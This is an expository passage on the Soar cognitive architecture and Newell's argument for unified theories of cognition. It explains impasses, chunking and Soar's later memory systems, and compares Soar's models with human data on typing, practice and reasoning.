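# "The Soar Papers" and Soar as a Candidate Unified Theory of Cognition

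## What is a unified theory of cognition, and why did Newell choose Soar as his example?

Soar is a computer architecture for intelligent behaviour. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, and researchers have used it to build artificial intelligence systems and to model how people think. Newell (1927–1992), who helped found artificial intelligence in the 1950s, made Soar the worked example in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), which urged cognitive scientists to look for one theory of the whole mind. *The Soar Papers*, a much longer work edited by Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1993), collects the research behind the example.

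### Architecture and knowledge

A cognitive architecture is the set of fixed structures and processes of a mind, as opposed to the knowledge the mind holds. The term comes from computing. A computer's hardware stays the same while the programs in its memory change, so one machine can keep an inventory or play a game. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) apply this distinction to people in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*.

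*A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) explains the idea of an architecture by comparing it to a word processor. The program has a fixed set of commands. One writer can use them to produce a letter and another to produce a calculus textbook, and nobody could work out either text by studying the program. The program still affects the writer's work, because setting equations is much easier in some word processors than in others. Lehman and colleagues summarise this relationship as behaviour equals architecture times content, so an architecture without content produces no behaviour.

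In a person, the content is mostly knowledge, including knowledge of the goal and of the task at hand. If the human architecture worked perfectly, psychologists could ignore it and predict a person's rational actions from their goals, situation and knowledge alone. But people respond slowly, forget, make slips of the tongue and see illusions, and Newell and colleagues trace many of these failings to the architecture. In their view, much psychological research has been studying the architecture by examining such failings one at a time.

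A unified theory of cognition is one set of mechanisms meant to account for all of cognition, from quick reactions to problem solving and learning. In his book, Newell writes of "a single system of mechanisms that operate together" (reprinted in *Mind Matters*, Carnegie Mellon University's 1992 booklet for a symposium in his honour). He added that such theories did not yet exist but were within reach.

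An architecture is the natural core of a unified theory because it is the part that stays the same from task to task. But it need not be uniform. Language and problem solving could each have their own fixed mechanisms, which would together still form an architecture. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this modular option and say that the Soar group chose to look for the smallest set of components common to as much of cognition as possible. This was a decision about research strategy that the arguments for unification do not require.

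### Newell's argument

Newell's argument for a unified theory of cognition began as a criticism of how psychologists worked. Newell (1972), *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, was a commentary on the papers of a Carnegie Mellon symposium (the essay is usually dated 1973, when the volume came out). He admired the experiments but could not see how their results would fit together. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were investigating, including only those for which he knew of at least one follow-up study. He then listed 24 either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as nature or nurture and serial or parallel processing. Psychologists seemed to be playing twenty questions with nature, settling one yes-or-no question and then going on to the next. Newell asked his audience to imagine thirty more years of this, with another hundred phenomena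 and another forty oppositions, and doubted that it would produce a mature science.

Newell's evidence was that the questions were never settled. For example, when people hear different items in each ear in quick succession, they find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them pair by pair. In the 1950s, Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch attention between the ears. Hundreds of papers later, an article in *Science* proposed a new explanation, that each item fades according to how long it has waited in memory. Newell didn't take a side, and he expected the article to settle nothing.

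Part of Newell's diagnosis concerned method. People can do the same task in different ways, so an experimenter who does not know which way a subject used cannot interpret the result, and averaging over several ways can produce a regularity that belongs to none of them. David Klahr's symposium paper nearly made this mistake. Klahr was measuring how long people take to see how many dots are in a small group. At one stage of the analysis, each extra dot added 66 milliseconds. When he kept only the responses that a single subject made without moving the eyes, the figure dropped to 25 milliseconds.

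Newell argued that psychologists need a theory of the control structure, meaning whatever determines the next mental operation, to find out which methods a person could be using. Most models had no such theory. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin described the memory stores precisely in their well-known 1968 model of memory, but they had to devise a separate account of control for each task. As long as psychologists were free to do this, someone could always propose another way the subject might have done the task, and the dispute would go on.

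Newell offered three remedies, which could run side by side:

- Build complete models that actually perform the experimental task, in place of flow diagrams that leave steps out.
- Take one complex task, such as chess, and make every study contribute to explaining it. Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis on mental multiplication came close. He estimated the half-dozen or more constants in his simulation from separate small experiments, and did not adjust them to fit the multiplication times.
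- Keep the many small tasks, but write a single program that performs them all and takes the instructions for each.

The unified theory grew out of the idea of a single program for many tasks. Newell already had in mind a production system, the only model of human control he knew of. A production system is a program made of if-then rules, called productions. Each rule acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory, which holds the system's current perceptions, beliefs and goals.

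By the time of the book, the complaint had become more hopeful. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) credits cognitive science with a massive number of good regularities and many "microtheories" that each explain a few of them, and says that the need to integrate these theories will keep growing. Lehman and colleagues compare microtheories to jigsaw pieces that different people have cut from the same picture in their own ways, so nobody can tell whether the pieces fit without trying to assemble the whole.

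The argument for a unified theory is that each of its assumptions has to fit many kinds of behaviour. In a microtheory of memory, the time it takes to retrieve an item only has to agree with experiments on memory. In a unified theory, the same retrieval step also occurs in typing, reading a sentence and solving a puzzle, so a value picked to suit one experiment will make the predictions for the others wrong. Newell and colleagues add that nearly every complete human performance involves perception, memory, decision and movement together, which makes it risky to theorise about one of them in isolation. Flexibility alone would not narrow the choice of architecture, because any programmable machine can behave flexibly. They also list demands that a human architecture has to meet all at once, including acting in real time, drawing on vast knowledge, using language, learning continually and developing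 from infancy.

Newell's argument shows that the mechanisms behind the regularities must be compatible, since one mind produces them all, but not that they are the same mechanisms, as Lehman and colleagues concede. The constraint is also weaker the more freedom modellers have to choose the content. If behaviour is architecture times content, a modeller who can give the program any knowledge can make almost any architecture fit. Newell's reasoning therefore supports attempting a unified theory better than it supports believing a particular one, and even the case for attempting one drew objections, as in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995).

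### Simon's preference for theories of limited range

Herbert Simon, who met Newell in 1952 and wrote *Human Problem Solving* (1972) with him, agreed that theories of thinking should be working programs and that it was a poor approach to build a separate small theory for every phenomenon. He disagreed with Newell about how much one program should try to cover. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon places Soar among the "unified" models and himself among those who aim at "models of middle range". His examples of the latter include the General Problem Solver, a model of problem solving that he and Newell built with the programmer Cliff Shaw, and EPAM, a model of how people learn verbal material. In his autobiography he wrote that such programs "do not pretend to model the whole mind and its control structure".

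Simon also did not share the worry behind Newell's 1972 essay. He said psychology was as cumulative as any other science, and thought that models of either size would help it accumulate knowledge by organising large bodies of data around the mechanisms that produced them.

The same article contains a good illustration of what a limited theory can do. Experiments by Alan Baddeley had shown that material stays in short-term memory for about 2 seconds unless a person rehearses it. Other experiments had shown that recovering a familiar unit, such as a word, takes about 300 milliseconds and that pronouncing it takes about 80 milliseconds per syllable. It follows that the longest list a person can hold satisfies

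2,000 = 300*C* + 80*S*

where *C* is the number of units and *S* the number of syllables. For one-syllable words this works out at about five words, and for three-syllable words at between three and four. All the constants come from earlier work, so the prediction is tightly constrained, and Simon needed no model of the rest of the mind to make it. Constraint, then, is not a privilege of unified theories. What the equation leaves out is the matter Newell cared about most: when a person will rehearse at all, and when the person will switch to some other way of remembering.

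Laird and Rosenbloom's account of Newell's career, *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), reports no rift between Newell and Simon. Each backed the kind of research he expected to be most productive. Simon's later memoir, *Allen Newell* (1997), describes Soar as the next step in Newell's work towards a general theory of mind, and says Newell knew that science has no final answers.

### How Soar arose

Soar did not start as a theory of human thought. In the second half of the 1970s Newell led a project to build very large production systems that would acquire their rules through instruction. Laird and Rosenbloom worked on it. Newell called it "a first-class failure". None of its systems could take general instructions, and the rules had no organisation above the level of the single rule. For his next attempt he turned to the problem space, an idea from his work with Simon. A problem space is a set of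 states and the operators that change one state into another. A problem solver searches it to reach a goal.

In the autumn of 1981 Newell wanted a tool for building problem spaces in an introductory course, and recruited Laird to help. They also wanted a common account of the "weak methods", general search strategies that need little knowledge of the task. In means-ends analysis, for example, a program finds the biggest difference between the present situation and the goal, then picks a step that reduces it. Earlier programs had such methods built in, or had to choose among them. Newell and Laird wanted a universal weak method that would remove the need to choose. The system would apply its knowledge of the task, and the resulting behaviour would amount to means-ends analysis in some cases and other methods in others.

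They tried data-flow diagrams and the programming language Lisp, but neither worked. They then turned to productions, which they had been avoiding, and adapted a production language that Rosenbloom had written. They called the system SOR, for state, operator and result, and soon renamed it Soar.

Laird's 1983 doctoral thesis dealt with subgoaling, in which the system sets a new goal whenever it reaches an impasse, a point where its knowledge doesn't determine what to do next. Meanwhile, Rosenbloom and Newell had been studying why people get faster with practice along much the same curve in so many tasks. Their explanation was chunking, which in Soar became the mechanism that stores the result of resolving an impasse as a new production. Laird and Rosenbloom recall that the three decided in the summer of 1983 to put their "intellectual bets" on Soar. For the first serious test, an engineering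 task, they rebuilt part of R1, a program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation.

It became clear only afterwards that Soar already had many of the properties needed to model human thinking. Then Harvard invited Newell to give the William James Lectures in the spring of 1987, and under that pressure he developed Soar into the basis of a unified theory. The deadline also pushed his graduate students to produce new models. The lectures became his 1990 book.

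This history matters because a resemblance to human thought is more impressive in a design made for engineering reasons than in one adjusted to fit human behaviour. But Soar was not independent of the human data. Newell and Simon had arrived at means-ends analysis and production systems by studying transcripts of people thinking aloud, and Laird and Rosenbloom say themselves that the resemblance is not very surprising given these roots.

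### Exemplar, candidate, established theory

Newell presented Soar as an example of a unified theory, not as the correct theory of the mind. In the *Précis* he calls it "an exemplar unified theory, not … the sole candidate", and says that cognitive science is not ready for a single theory and needs several attempts. An exemplar can show what a unified theory would look like, and that someone can build one, even if many of its details turn out to be wrong.

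A candidate has to do more than serve as an example. In a 1992 chapter that Laird and Rosenbloom quote, Newell said that unified theories should all play "Anything you can do, I can do", each trying to handle whatever the others handle well. He compared this to the high jump, where the height an athlete must clear to enter rises with the world record. Similarly, a new theory must reach a certain coverage and adequacy before anyone considers it. ACT*, which the psychologist John Anderson published in 1983 and which is an ancestor of today's ACT-R, had set the first threshold. Newell thought that Soar, though still "largely exemplary", had qualified too.

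A theory qualifies as a candidate if it covers enough of cognition, so two theories that contradict each other can both qualify, and a theory that stops growing can lose its place as the required coverage increases. To count as established, a theory would need evidence that favours it over its rivals, and Newell did not claim that for Soar.

The distinction mattered because Soar was unfinished. Laird and Rosenbloom, writing in the year Newell died, admit that it was "in many ways a weak vessel for this attempt". At the time of the lectures, it had little ability to interact with an environment, and most of the work on modelling human cognition was still under way. These gaps are serious in a theory that is supposed to cover everything from perception to action, but they matter less in a demonstration. Laird and Rosenbloom say the purpose was to show the field what a unified theory would be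 like and to get others to join the search.

### The two books

In *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell argues almost entirely by example. After describing the architecture, he applies it to quick responses to a signal, typing, memory, learning skills through practice, arithmetic puzzles, syllogisms, understanding sentences, taking instructions and a task that tracks children's development. The *Précis* acknowledges that the treatments "vary in depth and adequacy".

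*The Soar Papers*, the record of a research project, came out in July 1993, a year after Newell's death, in two volumes with more than 1,400 pages. It prints its 63 articles in order of publication, and the editors' introduction also sorts them by subject. The eight main topics are the direct precursors of Soar, the architecture, its implementation, intelligent capabilities (such as planning, learning and dealing with the outside world), domains of application, psychological modelling, perspectives on Soar, and using Soar. Psychological modelling is one topic among eight, in a project whose stated aim was a unified theory of both natural and artificial intelligence. Newell picked out the results that helped his case for unified theories of the human mind, while the collection also covers the engineering, including how the program was implemented and what people used it for.

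## How does Soar explain thinking and learning?

In the 1990 version of Soar, thinking is a series of choices among operators. Soar learns by storing the results of hard choices, so that the same choice is easy next time. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) describes this version as three levels, with memory at the bottom, decisions above it and goals at the top.

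### Problem spaces and memory

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space. *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) illustrates this with the eight puzzle, a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one gap. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, each operator slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is one particular arrangement. Soar generates states as it goes by applying operators, rather than holding a list of them all.

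Puzzles are easy to describe as searches. The Soar group describes routine tasks as searches too, although they don't seem to involve any searching. In a routine task, the group says, there is enough knowledge to pick the right operator at every step. On this view, an expert and a beginner use the same mechanism, but the expert has more knowledge to guide it.

Soar stores all long-term knowledge as productions. Working memory holds the current situation as a set of objects with attributes, such as an object of type cat with the name Fred and the colour green.

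In most earlier production systems, a production was an action, so the system had to choose one of the matching productions to fire. A production in Soar only retrieves knowledge. Its conditions describe when a piece of knowledge is relevant, and its action puts that knowledge into working memory. Soar doesn't need to choose between retrievals, so all matching productions fire in parallel. It chooses what to do in a separate step.

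### Preferences and decisions

Some productions retrieve preferences, which are statements about the merits of possible operators. An "acceptable" preference makes an operator a candidate. Others reject a candidate, rank it above or below another, or mark it as best or worst. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a baseball pitcher. One production proposes a curve ball, a second proposes a fast ball if the batter is left-handed, and a third ranks the curve ball higher when both are candidates.

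The decision cycle has two phases. During elaboration, productions fire in waves, because the knowledge that one retrieves can satisfy the conditions of another. When no more productions can fire, a fixed decision procedure, the same for every task, weighs the preferences and makes one choice. In the 1990 version, it could choose a problem space, a state or an operator. Because the procedure waits for the productions to finish, all the knowledge that the situation can evoke can affect the choice. A new perception can evoke new preferences on any cycle, so Soar can abandon a plan quickly.

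### Impasses and subgoals

Sometimes the preferences do not settle the choice, and Soar reaches an impasse. Rosenbloom and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- **Tie:** there are several candidates and not enough preferences to separate them.
- **Conflict:** the preferences contradict one another.
- **No-change:** there is nothing new to select, often because Soar has selected an operator but has no productions that can carry it out.
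- **Rejection:** the preferences rule out every candidate.

Whenever Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a subgoal to resolve it. Soar works on the subgoal with the same mechanisms it uses for any other task, and the subgoal has its own problem space, states and operators. This work can lead to another impasse, so subgoals can form a stack. If new information resolves an impasse higher in the stack, all the subgoals below it disappear. For example, if the catcher signals for a fast ball while the pitcher is trying to remember how each pitch has worked in the past, the signal settles which pitch to throw and the subgoal of remembering disappears.

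Soar also needs some way to begin work on a subgoal, so the group supplied 55 productions of default knowledge. Of these, 33 handle ties by setting up a lookahead search, in which Soar tries out the candidates internally and compares the results. Another ten handle cases where an operator cannot apply in the current state, by searching for a state in which it can. Rosenbloom and colleagues thought some of this knowledge must be innate but could not say how much, so the boundary between architecture and knowledge was not completely clear.

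### Chunking

Chunking stores the result of a subgoal as the action of a new production, called a chunk. To find the chunk's conditions, the architecture traces back through the productions that fired in the subgoal to the facts that were present before the impasse and that the result depended on. Because the chunk tests only these facts, it can also apply in situations that differ in other ways.

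Suppose the pitcher has no preference between the two pitches, and then remembers a windy day when he threw a fast ball to a left-handed batter who hit a home run. He decides on the curve ball. The chunk will favour the curve ball whenever both pitches are candidates, the batter is left-handed and the day is windy, whoever the batter is. As Lehman and colleagues point out, a chunk like this may be too general, since it can fire when the curve ball is the wrong choice. Soar never deletes a production, so it has to correct such a mistake by learning new productions that override the first.

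### A worked example: 22 − 3

Rosenbloom and colleagues demonstrate the whole mechanism on column subtraction. They chose it partly because it looks like a fixed procedure, which seems hard to treat as search or to learn by chunking. In their first version, they built the procedure into the productions, so Soar had little left to learn. In the second, they gave Soar one problem space with nine operators and no knowledge of when to use each. The operators write an answer, borrow, move between columns or do simple arithmetic, and productions propose all nine in every state.

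Before learning, the start of the problem goes like this:

1. Soar begins at the right-hand column, with 2 above 3. All nine operators are candidates and nothing separates them, so there is a tie.
2. In the resulting subgoal, Soar has to evaluate the candidates. Advice from a teacher makes it start with *write-difference*, which writes the difference between the two digits. Soar has no stored evaluation of this operator, which causes a second impasse, and it begins a lookahead search to see where the operator leads.
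3. *Write-difference* cannot apply, because 3 is larger than 2. This is a third impasse. Soar now looks for a state in which the operator could apply, and meets further impasses on the way. The solution is *borrow-into*, which adds ten to the top digit, but only after *borrow-from* has taken one from the column to the left.
4. With 12 on top, Soar can write 9. It already has the knowledge that a column with an answer counts as a partial success. It therefore marks *write-difference* as the best candidate, which resolves the original tie.

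Each resolved impasse is an opportunity for chunking. One of the productions that Soar learns is, in plain English:

> If the aim is to apply *write-difference*, and the bottom digit is greater than the top digit, then *borrow-into* is the best operator.

This production contains neither a 2 nor a 3. Separate operators do the arithmetic in their own subgoals, so the search that leads to *borrow-into* never depends on particular digits. With one or two such productions per operator, Soar can solve every column subtraction with a positive answer. The arithmetic chunks are much narrower. Each covers one pair of numbers, such as 12 and 3, and Soar gradually builds a subtraction table from them.

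When Soar is given 22 − 3 again, the ties do not occur. It immediately selects *write-difference*, and when that cannot apply, it immediately selects *borrow-into*. It moves left, changes the 2 to a 1, comes back, changes the other 2 to 12, and writes 9. Then it moves left again and copies down the 1, for an answer of 19.

Two impasses remain after learning, one when *write-difference* cannot apply and one when *borrow-into* cannot. Both involve making marks on the page. The researchers had turned chunking off for such goals because, with it on, Soar had learned to write all the answers and borrowing marks at the same time, which people do not do.

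The example shows search turning into a procedure, as the theory requires. But Soar didn't discover subtraction. Its test for success checks only that every column has an answer, not that the answers are right. The teacher's advice ensured that the first answer Soar found was correct, and chunking preserved the procedure that the advice had picked out.

### How long a thought takes

To be a theory of human cognition, Soar must specify how long its steps take. *Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (Lewis, Huffman and colleagues, 1990) assumes that one access to long-term memory takes on the order of 10 milliseconds. A decision cycle involves repeated accesses, so it takes on the order of 100 milliseconds.

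These figures come from Newell's division of human action into time bands, in which each level is roughly ten times slower than the one below.

| Time | Newell's band | In Soar |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 ms | Biological | The machinery beneath the architecture |
| About 10 ms | Biological, at its upper edge | Productions match and retrieve knowledge |
| About 100 ms | Cognitive | One decision cycle |
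| About 1 to 10 seconds | Cognitive | Sequences of operators, work on subgoals |
| Minutes to hours | Rational | Whole tasks, which goals and knowledge largely explain |
| Days to months | Social | Outside the scope of the architecture |

Accounts differ on which band the 10-millisecond level belongs to. Ludwig (2005), summarising Newell, puts it at the top of the biological band, while Rosenbloom and colleagues count it as the lowest level of the cognitive band. The durations assigned to Soar's steps are the same in both accounts.

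A rough calculation illustrates how learning could shorten the time Soar takes to solve 22 − 3. Nobody measured the times, and the number of decisions before learning is invented. After learning, Soar selects six operators at 100 milliseconds each, which takes 0.6 seconds, not counting looking, writing, and the decisions that select problem spaces and states. Before learning, each of those six choices begins as a tie. If resolving each tie took 20 decisions, the 120 extra decisions would bring the total to 12.6 seconds. Practice would have moved the task from the top of the cognitive band, or just beyond it, to near the bottom.

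The time scale limits what a Soar model can do. People read 200 to 300 words per minute, which leaves 200 to 300 milliseconds per word, or two to three decision cycles. A model that reads at that speed cannot stop to solve a problem at each word, so earlier chunking must have stored most of what it needs. But the estimate for a decision cycle, "on the order of 100 milliseconds", is loose enough that data implying 70 or 150 milliseconds would not count against it.

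### What was distinctive in 1990

Three commitments set Soar apart. It stored facts, skills and memories of events as productions in a single long-term memory. It learned only by chunking, and every goal arose from an impasse. By contrast, John Anderson's ACT* had a separate memory for facts, and its productions set goals deliberately.

The commitments supported one another. Because Soar had only one kind of long-term memory, one simple learning mechanism could handle all its learning, and having a single decision procedure meant that one mechanism could also generate every kind of subgoal. When the group wanted Soar to do something new, their rule was to look first for a way to do it with the existing mechanisms and to consider adding another only if that failed. Rosenbloom and colleagues recognised that specialised modules might be more efficient at their own jobs, but they expected to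 make up the difference by giving Soar more knowledge through programming or chunking.

Soar creates subgoals only when it reaches an impasse, but a modeller can arrange for an impasse to occur. The modeller writes a production that proposes a large operator, such as configuring a computer, and leaves out any productions that carry it out directly. Selecting the operator then causes an impasse, and the subgoal is in effect to configure the computer. Newell and colleagues say that this is how Soar gets the effect of deliberate goals. The programmer also supplied the task at the top of the goal stack, so the theory did not explain why a person takes up one task and not another.

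The single memory caused more trouble because Soar could learn a new fact from outside only by chunking, which required a subgoal in which Soar used the fact. In 1991 the group defended this by arguing that a person has to understand something to learn it, and that the work in the subgoal was that understanding. They conceded that if people can store a fact as given, Soar's method looks unnatural.

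### What Soar has added since

Soar kept its single production memory until the early 2000s. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) describes the additions that changed this. Laird's main purpose was to give artificial agents abilities that people take for granted, though he also expected the additions to widen the range of human behaviour that Soar could model.

**Semantic memory** stores facts, such as "dogs are animals." Researchers had spent years getting Soar to learn facts by chunking, which Laird judged possible but not easy. The agent had to interrupt its task and force an impasse. It also had to know in advance what forms the facts could take, and it could retrieve a fact later only if the cue matched exactly. With semantic memory, the agent puts a partial description into working memory and gets back the best match. Soar now weighs matches by how recently and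 how often the agent has used them, and by their links to what is in working memory. A canoeist who thinks of the word "bank" is therefore more likely to retrieve the side of a river than a financial institution.

**Episodic memory** stores experiences. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the current version, in which Soar automatically records a snapshot of its top-level situation at the end of every decision. An agent can retrieve the snapshot that best fits a cue and then step forwards or backwards from it, for example to recall where it last saw an object. Chunking was even less suited to storing experiences than to storing facts, because it records how Soar reached a result rather than everything that was happening at the time.

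**Reinforcement learning** adjusts choices in the light of reward. Chunking could not do this, since it learns only from impasses and only adds productions, whereas reward can follow any choice and may call for a small change to an existing production. Soar therefore gained numeric preferences, which estimate how much reward an operator will bring. In one common form of the method, the size of the adjustment depends on the error

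*δ* = *r* + *γQ*′ − *Q*

where *r* is the reward just received, *Q* is the estimate for the operator just used, *Q*′ is the estimate for the next operator, and *γ* is a discount on future reward. If things turn out better than expected, *δ* is positive and the estimate rises. Chunking and reinforcement learning can work together: chunking creates a production with an initial estimate, and experience then tunes it.

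**The spatial-visual system** represents images and the positions of objects in space. Symbols leave out details that some problems depend on, such as which capital letters are symmetrical about a vertical line. An agent with this system can picture the word "WOW", turn it upside down and read "MOM". It can also check for collisions by simulating a movement before making it. Laird reports that imagery made Soar orders of magnitude faster on some spatial problems.

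### What is left of uniformity

Soar has dropped two of its three commitments from 1990. It now has three long-term symbolic memories, for skills, facts and experiences, and several ways of learning. Chunking also applies in fewer cases than before. It requires that the decisions in a subgoal would come out the same way every time, so the current version does not use it when numeric preferences determined a decision.

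The third commitment has survived better. Impasses still produce the subgoals, which Laird now prefers to call "substates". However, he lists three types of impasse instead of four, and the decision procedure now selects only operators. Productions still control behaviour, and the newer memories affect it by placing their contents in working memory, where productions can respond to them.

The added mechanisms mean that Soar constrains its models less tightly. They are still consistent with the group's own rule of method, which allowed new mechanisms when the old ones proved inadequate, and they don't disqualify Soar as a unified theory, because such a theory's architecture need not be uniform. In *Using Diverse Cognitive Mechanisms for Action Modeling*, Laird, Xu and Wintermute show that Soar can predict the result of an action by using rules, episodic memory, semantic memory, mental imagery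 or by breaking the task into parts. People may well have all these options. But a psychologist who models a person's prediction now has to decide which of them the person used, and Newell complained in 1972 that psychologists were too free to make such choices. In 2008 Laird left for future work the question of how the additions affect Soar's standing as a unified theory.

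## How well did Soar's models match human behaviour, and what was Laird's part?

Soar's models matched human behaviour closely on a few tasks and only roughly on others. Many of the best numerical results came from earlier research on how people use computers. Laird designed much of the architecture the models ran on, but Newell's students and colleagues built most of the early models that psychologists could check against data.

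In their 1990 survey, Lewis and colleagues distinguished five ways a Soar model can account for behaviour. They did not rank the five, but some test the theory much more severely than others. The most demanding come first here.

| Kind of evidence | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-parameter prediction | Predict a measurement from constants fixed beforehand | Reaction times, typing |
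| Simulation of a think-aloud record | Reproduce one person's steps | Searching a help system |
| Account of individual differences | Explain why people answer the same problem differently | Syllogisms |
| Qualitative fit | Reproduce a pattern, such as which problems are harder | Completing a series |
| Demonstration of sufficiency | Perform the task at all | Controlling a robot |

### Reaction times and typing

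Lewis and colleagues credit Soar with zero-parameter predictions for four kinds of quick task: responding to a signal, choosing between two responses, typing from a written text, and tasks that vary in how naturally the response fits the signal. They add that this part of the theory built mostly on earlier work on human-computer interaction.

Typing is the best-documented case. *A Quantitative Model of Expert Transcription Typing* (John, 1993) describes a model from John's doctoral work with Newell. She built it in the Model Human Processor, a framework Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Newell had published in 1983. The framework models a person as perceptual, cognitive and motor processors working in parallel. Newell used John's model in his book as a guide to how Soar might type. Its results therefore support the timing assumptions he carried over into Soar, but the results did not come from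 a Soar program.

Two of the constants came from earlier experiments. Seeing a word and encoding its spelling takes 340 milliseconds, and one cognitive step, such as starting a letter, takes 50. The time to strike a key varies with skill, so John estimated it from a standard typing test. A typist who works at 60 words per minute needs 17,800 milliseconds for an 89-character sentence. Many steps overlap, and the ones that determine the total are one perceptual step, 38 cognitive steps and 90 finger movements (one is for the shift key):

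340 + 38 × 50 + 90*M* ≈ 17,800

*M* is 170 milliseconds, to the nearest ten. John then kept all three constants fixed and turned to 29 well-established facts about typing that the psychologist Timothy Salthouse had collected in 1986.

| Measurement | Predicted | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between keystrokes | 195 ms | 177 ms | 10.2% |
| Reaction time with two choices | 635 ms | 560 ms | 13.4% |
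| Extra delay when the same hand types the next letter | 50 ms | 45 ms | 11.1% |
| How far ahead a 70-word-per-minute typist looks | 12.2 characters | 15.5 characters | 21.3% |

The second prediction is a better test than the first. The first is almost built in, because someone who types 89 characters in 17,800 milliseconds averages 200 milliseconds per character. For the second, the model has to add up the times for a perception, two or three cognitive steps and a key press. But responses in Salthouse's version of the task were unusually slow. John notes that two-choice reactions typically take 300 to 400 milliseconds, and a prediction of 635 would be far too long for those.

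The model did better when Salthouse limited how much text people could see. His fastest typist worked from a display that showed between one and 19 characters. For a typist of about that speed, the model predicted that the median gap between keystrokes would rise from 96 milliseconds with an unlimited view to 456 with a single visible character. Its average error across the conditions was 15.8%. It also predicted what happened when typists had to respond to a tone as they typed. Their reactions slowed from 269 to 431 milliseconds, while the gap between keystrokes hardly changed. John got this result by combining her typing model with a model of the reaction task, which is the kind of integration Newell wanted from a unified theory.

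A weakness in John's work was that she had no independent evidence of how often typists read jumbled letters as whole words, as syllables or one letter at a time. When she gave three possible strategies equal weight, the average error was 43.8%. Leaving one of them out for the jumbled text cut the error to 18.1%, but she made that choice after seeing the data, a freedom Newell had complained about in 1972.

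John judged 16 of the 29 predictions to be as precise as the data allowed, counting a numerical prediction as a success if it came within 20%. Another five were right only in direction, and the model did not cover the remaining eight. It did not account for most typing errors because it never makes a mistake. A later model of the same type predicted that a proposed new workstation would slow telephone operators down, which nobody had expected, and a field trial confirmed the prediction.

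### The law of practice

The practice curves that Newell and Rosenbloom compared around 1980 showed people improving quickly at first and then more and more slowly. As Laird and Rosenbloom recall in *In Pursuit of Mind*, the curves all turned out to be power laws. In its simplest form, the law is

*T* = *B* · *N*^(−*a*)

where *T* is the time taken on trial *N*, *B* is the time taken on the first trial, and *a* sets the rate of improvement. If the first attempt takes 10 seconds and *a* is 0.4, the tenth takes about 4 seconds and the hundredth about 1.6. Nine more trials save six seconds, and the next ninety save only 2.4.

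Newell and Rosenbloom used chunking to explain why improvement slows. One task they studied has ten lights and ten buttons. Some of the lights come on, in one of 1,023 possible patterns, and the person presses the matching buttons. Someone who has stored a response to one state of two neighbouring lights can use it on about a quarter of the trials, but a response to one pattern of all ten is useful only once in 1,023 trials. People therefore learn the small chunks early. The large ones would save more time, but the chances to learn and use them are rare, so improvement slows.

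Newell and Rosenbloom first implemented this explanation in an earlier production language. In Soar, chunking doesn't automatically produce a gradual curve. In the subtraction example, Soar learned nearly everything it needed in one pass. The curve is smooth only if the task has many patterns and the chunks build up from small to large.

Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged the power law of practice in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They fitted power and exponential curves to data from 475 people in 24 experiments, and the exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set. On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, so the relative rate of learning stays constant.

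Averaging can hide a constant rate of improvement. Suppose two people both start at 10 seconds. One cuts their time by half with each block of trials, and the other by a tenth. Their average falls by 30% in the first block, 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although neither person's rate has changed. Newell himself warned in 1972 that averages can show a pattern that no individual shows. If Heathcote and colleagues are right, chunking explained the shape of the averages but not how individuals learn. People might still learn by chunking, but the power law would no longer be evidence for it.

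### Following one person's thoughts

Browser-Soar simulates 67 seconds of a programmer searching a help system for a graphics command, which is time for about 670 decisions on Soar's timescale. Most of the behaviour was routine and fitted GOMS, a scheme by Card, Moran and Newell that describes skilled computer use in terms of goals, operators, methods and selection rules. But the programmer also opened three unhelpful help texts and changed search strategy twice, which a fixed hierarchy of goals does not allow for. Browser-Soar handles these departures from routine with an operator that evaluates new items. Soar proposes this operator whenever something new comes within the scope of attention, and it can interrupt any other activity.

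The simulation is very detailed, but it covers about a minute of one person's behaviour, and its builders knew what the person had done. Browser-Soar shows that the architecture can model this mixture of routine and interruption, but it did not predict when the programmer would change strategy. A simulation of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, made more use of the architecture's own mechanisms. In that model, chunking accounts for a change of strategy during the task.

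Thad Polk's model of syllogisms addressed differences between people. Many people who are told that all artists are beekeepers and some beekeepers are chemists conclude that some artists are chemists, which does not follow. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had proposed that people reason by imagining a situation in which the premises are true. On this view, people make the mistake when they imagine an artist who keeps bees and is also a chemist, and don't consider other situations that fit the premises. Polk and Newell represented these mental models as states in a Soar problem space. Polk, Newell and Lewis then extended the theory to other short reasoning tasks, using the same decision cycle and impasses as the rest of Soar.

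Lewis and colleagues say that by 1990 the syllogism model accounted for individual differences in detail. Such a model needs settings that can vary from person to person, and the modeller has to find the ones that fit. Polk, Newell and Kurt VanLehn wrote software to do this and used it on models with well over ten billion possible combinations of settings.

Even with that much freedom, the model could not fit every possible set of answers. There are 64 standard pairs of premises. If a person can give any of nine responses to each, there are 9^64, or about 10^61, possible sets of answers, and ten billion combinations of settings could produce only a tiny fraction of them. The greater worry is that a modeller who already knows which mistakes people make can include settings that produce them.

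### Series and sentences

Tony Simon's SC-Soar completes series such as A, B, A, C, A, ?. It reads the letters one at a time and looks for pairs that are identical or related by their position in the alphabet. From these it guesses how often the pattern repeats, then reads the series again in groups, here AB, AC, A?. The first letter of each group stays the same and the second advances by one, so the answer is D. SC-Soar tests each guess by predicting the remaining letters.

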